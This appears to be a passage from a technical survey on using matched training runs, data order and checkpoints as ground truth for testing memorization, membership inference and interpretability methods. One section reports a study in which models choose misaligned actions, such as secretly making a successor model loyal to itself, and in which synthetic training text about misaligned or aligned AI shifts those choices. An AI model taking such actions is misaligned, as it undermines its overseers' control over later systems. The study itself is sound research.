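The largest collection of matched runs is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). It covers 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, or 1,050 models in total. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens. The 1B models have three complete runs per corpus, but at smaller sizes the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. The whole project took about 820,000 GPU hours.

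Some pairs of corpora are better controlled than others. Four variants of the Dolma 1.7 corpus each leave out specific material: code, code and mathematics, Reddit, or Flan, a collection of instruction data. Dolma contains 2.3 trillion tokens, so these models, unlike the deduplicated Pythia models, could train without repeating text. Another group mixes Dolma with a second corpus in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, so a tester can check whether a behavior changes steadily with the proportion. Two unrelated web corpora differ in far more ways, including where the text came from and how their makers filtered it.

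Magnusson and colleagues tested whether developers can choose training data for a large model by comparing datasets on small ones. Ranking datasets by the performance of 150M-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would produce the better 1B-parameter model in about 80% of pairs. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes predicted more accurately for the same amount of compute. Some errors came from noise, and others presumably arose because one dataset was better for small models and the other for larger ones, but the team found it hard to tell these cases apart. Ground truth established with small models may therefore not hold for larger ones.

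For some corpora, the standard deviation between 1B runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks. If Pythia runs vary that much, nearly every difference in the Pythia table could be noise.

A benchmark is better at distinguishing two corpora when its scores vary little across seeds and widely across corpora. Magnusson and colleagues found that MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, works well because its noise is low, while ARC-Easy works well because different corpora produce widely different scores. The metric also matters. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting which corpus was better, but the probability they gave to correct answers predicted it about 80% of the time. Switching to this metric didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

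### Filtered data and the border with planting

Researchers built other matched suites because they wanted to remove something from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) investigated whether filtering out text about dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, could keep a model from acquiring dangerous capabilities, with the aim that this protection would survive later tampering with the weights. Filtering was broadly effective at preventing the unwanted knowledge, though it had limitations.

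EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* suite has 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters, according to the model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered*. One is the unfiltered baseline, and the other 17 had filtered data or other safety interventions. There are 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing, the final stage of base-model training. The suite's collection page lists one model with a strong filter in both stages and another with a strong filter in pretraining and a weak one in annealing. Testers could use these two models to check whether a method can identify the stage at which some of the data was removed.

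Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reused the unfiltered model to study whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself. A language model had written the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The figures are the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

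| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic text on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic text on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model has a complication similar to that of the deduplicated Pythia models. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team replaced them with repeats of documents it had kept.

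The two models with synthetic text are much closer to the cake model, because the team picked a behavior and then produced text to teach it. For each of the 2,671 article questions, language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar scenario and chose the aligned or the misaligned action. The team produced no documents for the textbook questions, so results on those questions show that the aligned behavior carried over to new questions and the misaligned behavior didn't.

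Tice and colleagues trained each variant once, and their error bars cover only variation in prompt wording. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but the rise from 45% to 51% is harder to judge without knowing how much these scores vary between seeds. The rise also reversed in post-training. After all the models had gone through the same SFT and DPO, the one trained on extra misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Ground truth established for a base model can therefore be wrong for the chat model made from it.

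Ground truth can reasonably be called planted if someone wrote or edited training text to produce the behavior that the test measures, and natural otherwise. By this standard, the deduplicated Pythia models and the DataDecide models provide natural ground truth. The Deep Ignorance models are less clear, because their makers had a particular capability in mind but removed existing text, as a company might do for a real product. The pronoun-swapped models are closer to planted ones, since Biderman and colleagues edited the text to shift a bias they planned to measure. The models trained on synthetic stories about AI are planted, even though this happened during pretraining.

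A training cut-off date is easy to document but changes many things about the text at once. The model Talkie was trained on text from before 1930, which affects the vocabulary, subjects and kinds of documents in its training data. A tester who wanted to attribute a behavior to the date would need a comparison model trained in the same way on later text, and even then could only attribute the behavior to all these differences together. A series of models with successive cut-offs would narrow down the cause. Talkie is more useful for questions about what a model can't have learned. If a method attributes one of Talkie's answers to knowledge of a later event, either the method is wrong or some later text got into the training data.

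### Naming the difference without being told

Matched suites would make a demanding test for model diffing. A tester could use a diffing method to describe how the training data of two unlabeled models differed, then grade the description against the developers' records, the same way researchers grade descriptions of planted false facts.

Such a test should include pairs of models trained on the same data. The 1B DataDecide models provide 75 of these pairs, since each of the 25 corpora has three runs. Any difference in data that a method reports for these pairs is a false alarm. Three runs per corpus also give nine pairs of models for comparing any two corpora. If a method reports that one model was not trained on Reddit data, it should do so for most of the nine pairs.

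The tester should first confirm that the documented difference measurably changed the models. Deduplication barely affected benchmark accuracy, so it would be unfair to expect a method to detect a difference there. The tester would do better to compare how often the models recite passages that appear many times in the standard Pile.

The grading rules also need to distinguish causes from consequences. A method might report that the model trained without Reddit writes more formally. This may be true, and may result from the missing data, but it doesn't identify Reddit as the missing source. One solution is to give the method the list of Dolma's four omissions and have it choose the one that applies. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

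Methods that subtract one model's activations from another's assume that a given direction in the activations has the same meaning in both models. This is reasonable for a model before and after fine-tuning but not for two models trained separately from scratch, so most pairs in these suites are better suited to methods that compare outputs. The pronoun-swapped models are an exception, because each shares at least 79% of its training with the original.

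## Known data order and known training sets within a single run

Testers can avoid training matched models if a recorded run shuffled its data. At any checkpoint, the model has trained on a random part of the text and not yet on the rest, so the two parts are comparable on average, like the groups in a randomized clinical trial. If the model predicts the earlier text better, training on it is the likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the random assignment happened for reasons unrelated to the study.

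### Estimating memorization without retraining

Counterfactual memorization is the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text without that training. Nobody can observe the second value for a text the model did train on. Some researchers have estimated it by training many models with and without the text, but this gives only an average over runs.

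In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimated it from a single run with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose a model trains on a batch B at step g, and V is a set of held-out texts that it never trains on. Y(B, c) is the average log-likelihood of the texts in B at checkpoint c, which is higher when the model predicts them better. The estimated memorization of B at checkpoint c is:

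τ = [Y(B, c) − Y(B, g−1)] − [Y(V, c) − Y(V, g−1)]

Log-likelihood is loss with the sign reversed, so the same calculation works with losses. Here are four made-up values:

| | Loss just before training on the batch | Loss at a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 3.00 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| Held-out text | 2.90 | 2.80 | −0.10 |

The difference between the changes is −0.30 − (−0.10) = −0.20, so training on the batch lowered its loss by 0.20. Looking only at the batch would give 0.30, which includes the model's general improvement over the same period. Comparing only the later losses would give 0.10, which is too low because the batch was harder to predict from the start.

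The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's loss on it would have fallen by the same 0.10 as the loss on the held-out text. Nobody can check this directly, but random order makes it plausible. It is also a weaker assumption than that the two groups are equally easy to predict. It could fail if, for example, the held-out set contained much more code than the batch and the model was improving faster on code than on prose. If the training data includes a near-copy of a held-out text, the model has partly trained on the comparison group, and the estimate will probably be too low.

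### What the Pythia models memorized

Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text and focused on the first pass through the data. Because the regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they grouped all the batches between consecutive checkpoints and sampled 100 sequences from each group. They compared these with 2,000 held-out sequences.

Every group showed some memorization right after the model trained on it. The effect was stronger earlier in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Much of it then faded, and by the end of the first pass the estimates for many groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Memorization at that point was strongest for the most recent groups. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the 70M model had no lasting memorization. The pattern in the 12B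 model was predictable from the 410M model.

The team's explanation is that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just stored, while small updates near the end leave it in place. If so, developers who need to train on a text but don't want the model to memorize it should put it early in the run.

Biderman and colleagues, however, had found that a sequence's position in the training order didn't affect whether the same models memorized it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two teams disagree because they used different metrics and statistics. This is plausible, since a count of memorized sequences could easily miss a small shift in average log-likelihood.

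Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes how Hoyeon Chang and colleagues restarted OLMo training from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted new information about every 100 steps, leaving the rest of each batch unchanged. The model's confidence in a new fact showed a similar rise and decline, jumping after each exposure and then slowly fading. The model memorized facts quickly when they were repeated exactly, but it also forgot them faster than when they were paraphrased.

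These estimates could serve as ground truth for testing attribution methods that are meant to measure how much training on a batch improved the model's predictions of that batch. A tester can compare a method's scores with the difference-in-differences estimates. But the estimates are only averages over groups, and they cover only the effect of a text on predictions of that same text, so they can't show, for example, which batches made a model more likely to refuse requests.

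Attribution methods that rely on public checkpoints also have to approximate. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* scores each Pythia training example by how far its update moved the weights toward their final values. It treats all examples between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the earlier one, and it has no untrained comparison group. The score therefore describes a step in the actual run and does not estimate what would have happened without that example.

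A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than models whose whole training lasted 20 or 40 billion tokens. Ground truth for a mid-run checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a model that has completed its training schedule.

### Comparing words on either side of a cutoff

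Some nonrandom choices in a training record are arbitrary enough to allow a similar comparison. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in it, the model processes the word as one token, and otherwise as two or more. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much this affects the probability a model gives to the word.

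Common tokenizers fill their vocabularies with frequent character sequences, so comparing all the words inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading. But these tokenizers add one entry at a time and stop at a preset size, such as 32,000, so the entry ranked 31,990th should have much in common with the one that would have ranked 32,010th. The team continued the ranking past the cutoff and looked for a jump in probability at that point, a method called regression discontinuity.

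In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, being in the vocabulary raised a word's log-probability by as much as 2.88, making it about 17 times as likely. In models with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, or 2.7 times as likely. These are averages for words near the cutoff, and the effect could differ for very common words.

Researchers can also use difference-in-differences to compare separate runs. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much a grammar score changes when training switches from text alone to text with images, and compares this change between standard models and models that reuse their layers. Effects of the new data that both designs share cancel out. If the two designs respond differently to the new text, that difference remains in the result, so the images may not be the cause of the result.

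### Membership inference and the date problem

Membership inference means determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted works, leaked test questions and private information. A typical method gives each text a score. The simplest score is the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training text than on other text. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random member (a text from the training data) above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1.

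An open corpus provides exact labels for this task. For models with undisclosed data, many researchers instead chose non-members by date. The WikiMIA benchmark takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates can't have trained on the later pages.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that a method can do well on this benchmark without using the model. They labeled a text a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. This identified 52% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published method, which used the model, identified 43% at the same error rate. A classifier that used only word counts identified 95%.

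The team found such baselines, called blind baselines, that beat the best reported results on all eight benchmarks they examined. Narrowing the gap in dates didn't fully solve the problem. One benchmark compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference deadline that month. Another benchmark, for image models, had no cutoff date. Its non-members were captions machine-translated into English, and a blind baseline could still identify some members by their unusual wording or characters.

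These benchmarks would be bad tests even if every label were correct, because the groups differ in ways other than membership. A high score may mean that a method can detect training data, or only that it can detect recent writing. A blind baseline, which is a classifier without access to the model, is an easy check for any test built from a training record. If it can separate the groups, success on the test doesn't show that a method learned anything from the model.

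### Matched groups on Pythia

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models of all sizes, using members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. AUC stayed below 0.6 for every attack on every source of text except GitHub code, where it reached 0.72.

They then changed only the non-members. The table shows AUCs for the 12B model on Wikipedia text. The filtered column uses only non-members in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences also appear in the training data.

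| Method | Matched non-members | Articles from August 2023 onward | Filtered for low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Loss on the least likely tokens | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Loss divided by compressed file size | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

All three columns use the same model and methods, and all the labels are correct. The filter selects the non-members least like the training data, which a model would predict worse anyway, even though filtering seems a sensible precaution against mislabeled texts.

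Deduplication can cause a subtler version of this problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a corpus with two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both are in the training set, but checking the test set against the training set removes neither if both are in the test set. The two sets then contain different proportions of duplicates. On some published splits that Duan and colleagues had filtered for overlap, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

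Data order offers a way around this. Wang and colleagues took the deduplicated Pythia models at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass, and used earlier text as members and later text as non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as they should. Six published methods did no better, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.51 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This design works only if the later text comes from the first pass. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the first pass through the 207-billion-token corpus ends near step 98,700, and any text after that is text the model has already trained on.

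Scores this close to chance fit the memorization results, in which most groups left little measurable trace by the end of the first pass. They also show how much a benchmark's difficulty depends on the choice of groups. In *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) used OLMo's recorded data order to build several tests. Their method did well when members and non-members covered very different subjects and failed when the two groups were nearly identical, even though all the labels came from the same record.

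### How much a stronger method can detect

The poor results could mean that the models retain almost no trace of individual texts, or that the methods are too weak to detect it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method that used much more compute. They trained over 4,000 models, each on a random half of a dataset. For any text, some of these models had trained on it and others hadn't, so the team could check which group's losses on that text were closer to a target model's loss.

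This beat guessing, so the models retain some trace of their training texts. But when models trained once on a typical amount of data, AUC never reached 0.7, even with 128 comparison models per target. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Training a 44M model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Texts from later in training also tended to be easier to detect, which agrees with Lesci and colleagues' findings.

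In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) extended matched tests to mid-training and post-training. They drew non-members for OLMo 2 from the same sources as the training data, then chose members with similar wording and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind word-counting classifier scored within 0.02 of chance on every type of text. The best average AUC among 18 methods was 0.68, reached by two methods. One of them was among the simplest tested and divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

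Without the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one set of mathematical web pages, the AUC for plain loss rose by 0.29 while the AUC for loss divided by file size fell by 0.31. A confound can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Even the matched scores may be somewhat too high. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that share few 13-word sequences with the training data, a filter similar to the one that raised scores on Pythia. Their word-counting classifier rules out differences in vocabulary, but it can't detect differences in word order or phrasing.

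It is also unclear whether a near-copy of a training text should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, one method flagged fewer than 1% of these altered texts. The altered texts are technically non-members, but someone worried about a leaked document would want to find them. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), which proposes a newer detection method, makes a similar point about paraphrases that preserve sensitive information.

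The clearest exception in *OLMo-Detect* was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that Ai2 included in mid-training. The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on it, and the five best averaged 0.99 on the 32B Olmo 3 model. Repetition doesn't seem to explain this, since some ordinary web text appeared more often in training and was much harder to detect. Testers can use GSM8K as a positive control without having to insert data into the training set themselves. If a method detects GSM8K but fails on ordinary web pages, the model may contain no detectable trace of those pages.

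## Induction heads across training checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a model acquired an ability as well as what it memorized. Some interpretability methods are meant to detect such changes, or developmental stages, from a model's weights or activations. Testing these methods requires a change whose timing researchers have already measured another way. The best-documented such change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time.

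### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from the tokens with high weights.

An induction head follows a simple rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, predict B. Suppose the text so far is "tin owl red tin". The rule predicts "owl", and the model needs two heads in different layers to apply it. The first, called a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position:

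| Position | Token | Preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tin | none |
| 2 | owl | tin |
| 3 | red | owl |
| 4 | tin | red |

The second head is the induction head. At position 4, the current token is "tin", so the head gives most of its weight to the position whose preceding token was "tin", which is position 2. It copies the token there, "owl", and makes it more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, even two that never appeared together in the training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it, because the second head depends on the first one's output.

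Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify these heads by testing them on random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. They use two scores:

- **Prefix matching.** The model reads 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score is the average weight that the head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If it gives "owl" 80% of its weight in the example above, that position contributes 0.8.
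- **Copying.** This measures how much the head's output favors the token it is giving weight to over the other tokens in the sample. It runs from −1, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only that one.

An induction head needs to score well on both prefix matching and copying. In models with more than 16 layers, the team found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, so ground-truth labels based on attention weights alone would include some heads that don't copy.

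Real induction heads also do more than the rule describes. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced heads' attention patterns with idealized ones. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to also match the last two tokens recovered another 10 percentage points. One induction head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model matched words across English, French and German.

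### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, including one with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th.

In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. This happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although the paper gives 1 to 3 billion for its small models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

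The models' predictions changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two experiments suggest that the connection is causal. In the first, the team altered the architecture so that a single attention head could use information about the preceding token. One-layer models then went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In the second, the team removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

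Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence this way:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small standard models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large models had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, and the team didn't remove any heads from them. The evidence for these models is mostly the coincidence in timing, examples of individual heads, and similarity to small models. Learning to combine heads across layers might have made several mechanisms possible at once, including induction heads.

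The models are also not fully independent tests of whether the transition recurs. The team trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset received the same examples in the same order. But some small models trained only on books also underwent the transition, so one unusual batch is unlikely to have caused it.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

"In-context learning" also often refers to few-shot learning, which means performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Earlier studies, including *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), found that removing induction heads reduced this ability. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that it depends mostly on other heads.

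Function-vector heads are attention heads whose output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much the insertion helped the model give the correct answer.

The study covered 12 models, seven of them from the deduplicated Pythia series. In seven of the 12, the top 2% of heads by induction score didn't overlap at all with the top 2% by function-vector score. But function-vector heads tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing the top induction heads could also remove some heads that represented the task.

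When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads on the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had measured, though the gap shrank as model size increased.

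So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on synthetic sequences after all their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. An answer key should therefore name the ability as "continuing repeated patterns" or "lower loss later in a passage", because "in-context learning" could mean either.

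### A test for developmental methods

The induction transition is useful as ground truth because anyone can measure it without using the method being tested. The prefix-matching and copying scores take little computation and show which heads changed and when. The transition also recurs across model sizes and datasets, so a tester can check a method on more than one model.

To test a method that divides a training run into stages, the tester can compute both scores for every head at every checkpoint, then check whether the method places a boundary where the scores rise and identifies the heads whose scores rose. One-layer models are a useful negative control because Olsson and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the transition in their small models. A method that reports the same boundary in a one-layer model may be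 detecting the learning-rate schedule.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is one candidate for such a test. It measures a model's complexity by how precisely training must set its weights. Lau and colleagues introduced it in 2023, building on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

Consider all the weight settings near the trained weights w* that increase the loss by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of these settings:

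V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC (the full formula can also include a logarithmic factor). A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work almost as well, and the model is simple in this sense.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the values of w with a loss below ε form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near 0, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times narrower but the second only 10 times narrower.

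Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Researchers instead start from w*, make many small random changes that favor low loss and keep the weights nearby, and record the average loss:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. A common choice is β = 1/log n. In the w² example, the average loss nearby is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct value, ½. With real networks, the result depends on the sampling settings, so testers should keep those settings the same when comparing checkpoints.

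*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the measure to parts of a model. To get a value for one head, researchers vary only that head's weights. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, which shows what the head has specialized in.

The study applied this to two-layer, attention-only transformers. The heads' values followed similar curves at first, then diverged, with each type of head showing a distinctive pattern. By the end of training, induction heads had lower values than heads that had memorized common word sequences. This makes sense because one copying rule is simpler than a long list of phrases.

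A low value alone doesn't identify an induction head, because heads that match opening and closing brackets had low values too. Interpreting the results therefore requires another way to classify the heads. Induction heads are also easiest to study in tiny models like these, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on a model with billions of parameters.

Related methods also take the training data into account. Susceptibilities estimate how a part of the model would respond to slight changes in the mix of training text. Stagewise attribution estimates a training example's influence separately at different points in training, because the same example may help at one stage and hurt at another. Induction heads would be a reasonable first test for both. For instance, susceptibility estimates should be higher for induction heads than for most heads when the change is additional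 repeated text.

### How closely checkpoints date the transition

A developer's choice of when to save checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints for each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

The Pythia checkpoints nearest to the formation of induction heads are at steps 512 and 1,000. If a head is absent at the first and present at the second, it formed between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens into training. If it is still forming at step 1,000, it can next be examined at 4.2 billion tokens. The model trained on about 500,000 sequences between steps 512 and 1,000, and the public checkpoints are too far apart to identify which of them came just before the head formed.

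Other suites also save early checkpoints too far apart to date early changes precisely. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could distinguish morally loaded words from neutral ones by step 1,000. Since that is the first checkpoint after the start of training, the change could have happened at any point in the first 2.1 billion tokens.

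In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models including Pythia and OLMo 2, sampling checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. That spacing was fine enough to show that models acquire many skills in a similar order, starting with copying, but the induction transition was probably over by the first checkpoint they used after the start of training.

| Models and checkpoints | Spacing near the transition | Checkpoints between 1 and 5 billion tokens |
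|---|---|---|
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | About 50 million tokens | About 80 |
| Large models of Olsson and colleagues | Each at twice the previous step | 2 or 3 |
| Pythia | 1 to 2 billion tokens | 3 |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | 2.1 billion tokens | 2 |
| Sample used by Liu and colleagues | About 20 billion tokens | 0 |

A method that dates the transition to step 900 of a Pythia run therefore can't get credit for being more precise than one that dates it to step 600. A tester who needs more precision could rerun the first 1,000 steps of a small Pythia model, less than 1% of its training, and save checkpoints more often, though the rerun might not match the original exactly.

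### Tuning to a famous answer

Everyone who develops a method of this kind already knows about induction heads, so they can adjust the method's settings until a boundary appears in the right place, perhaps without realizing that they are fitting the method to the test.

One precaution is to fix the settings before changing when the transition happens. The altered architecture from Olsson and colleagues changes the timing, and changing the context length, the amount of text a model processes at once, may also do so. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time. They derived this for a minimal task and a modified transformer, and it may not hold for ordinary language models.

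Another option is a task with more stages. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, researchers trained transformers on sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous token. The models started with uniform predictions, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to predicting from which tokens had followed which. The researchers also found evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the final switch. A method that detects only that switch would miss an earlier stage that is equally well documented.

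The transition may also be too easy to detect. Olsson and colleagues describe it as the only interruption in the loss curve's steady flattening during training, so a method may detect it only because the method is sensitive to loss. Testers should compare the method with a baseline that uses only the loss curve, much like the blind baselines for membership inference.

Other changes are much less noticeable. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and strengthen gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of these heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later declined. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help models learn the more complex one, but also consider that these heads may combine several functions. Detecting this gradual change would be a harder test for a method, and the right answer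 would be less certain.

Biderman and colleagues report a later change that would be harder to find. After about 65,000 steps, the Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose relevant terms were common in the training data. Earlier checkpoints didn't show this relationship, and smaller models mostly didn't either.

Even the date of a change can depend on how the change is defined. Liu and colleagues found that models learned skills in a consistent order when a skill counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. The order was no longer consistent when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. The accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed afterwards, although adding noise to the activations revealed later changes. If a developmental method finds no change after the induction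 transition, its measure may already have reached its ceiling.

### A known effect without a known cause in the data

For induction heads, the change in the model is well measured, but the training record doesn't show which data caused it. With most other natural ground truth, the tester has a record of the data and must work out how it affected the model.

Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, so near-duplicate documents aren't necessary. Names and phrases still recur within ordinary documents, which may be enough for the heads to form. Tom Lieberum, who also replicated some of the original results, found that models easily learned induction from synthetic sequences only four tokens long. He suggested that its formation depends mainly on how much it helps predict the data.

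If so, there may be no short list of responsible documents. Almost any large sample of natural text contains repetition, so leave-one-out attribution would probably give every source a score near zero. An experiment could instead reduce repetition throughout the training text and measure whether induction heads form later or not at all. Small models and short runs would be enough. The edited text would also differ from the original in other ways, so the tester would need a control text that is edited just as heavily but keeps its repetition.

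## Comparing base and chat models when the post-training data is public

Changes from post-training are easier to trace to data than the formation of induction heads, because each stage has its own dataset and, in a full release, its own checkpoint. For example, the only training data used between the Olmo 3 7B Instruct checkpoints before and after DPO was one published set of preference pairs.

The developers of Llama and Qwen released base and chat weights but not the post-training data. If a method indicates that a chat model uses more emoji than its base model, a tester can confirm this by counting emoji, but can't find out which training stage caused the increase or whether the data contained the same pattern.

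| Comparison | New training data | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | Example responses | The chat format, and whether the model answers at all |
| SFT and DPO | Preference pairs | Very little |
| DPO and RL | Prompts, plus text the model wrote during the run | Very little, but the written text is rarely public |
| Base and final chat model | All of the above | All of the above |

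Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, used this design on ten model series with public checkpoints for every stage, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in other varieties, then measured whether the replies matched the user's English. On their scale, 1 means the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the replies don't differ.

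For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RL. Comparing only the first and last models would show the drop but not that SFT and DPO each caused about half of it.

Even so, the DPO half is the effect of DPO on a model that had already gone through this particular SFT. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a stage's own effect can't be separated from effects inherited from earlier stages using a single sequence. Its experiments therefore compare five paths (SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or a form of RL, and SFT followed by both in either order), whereas a released model has only one.

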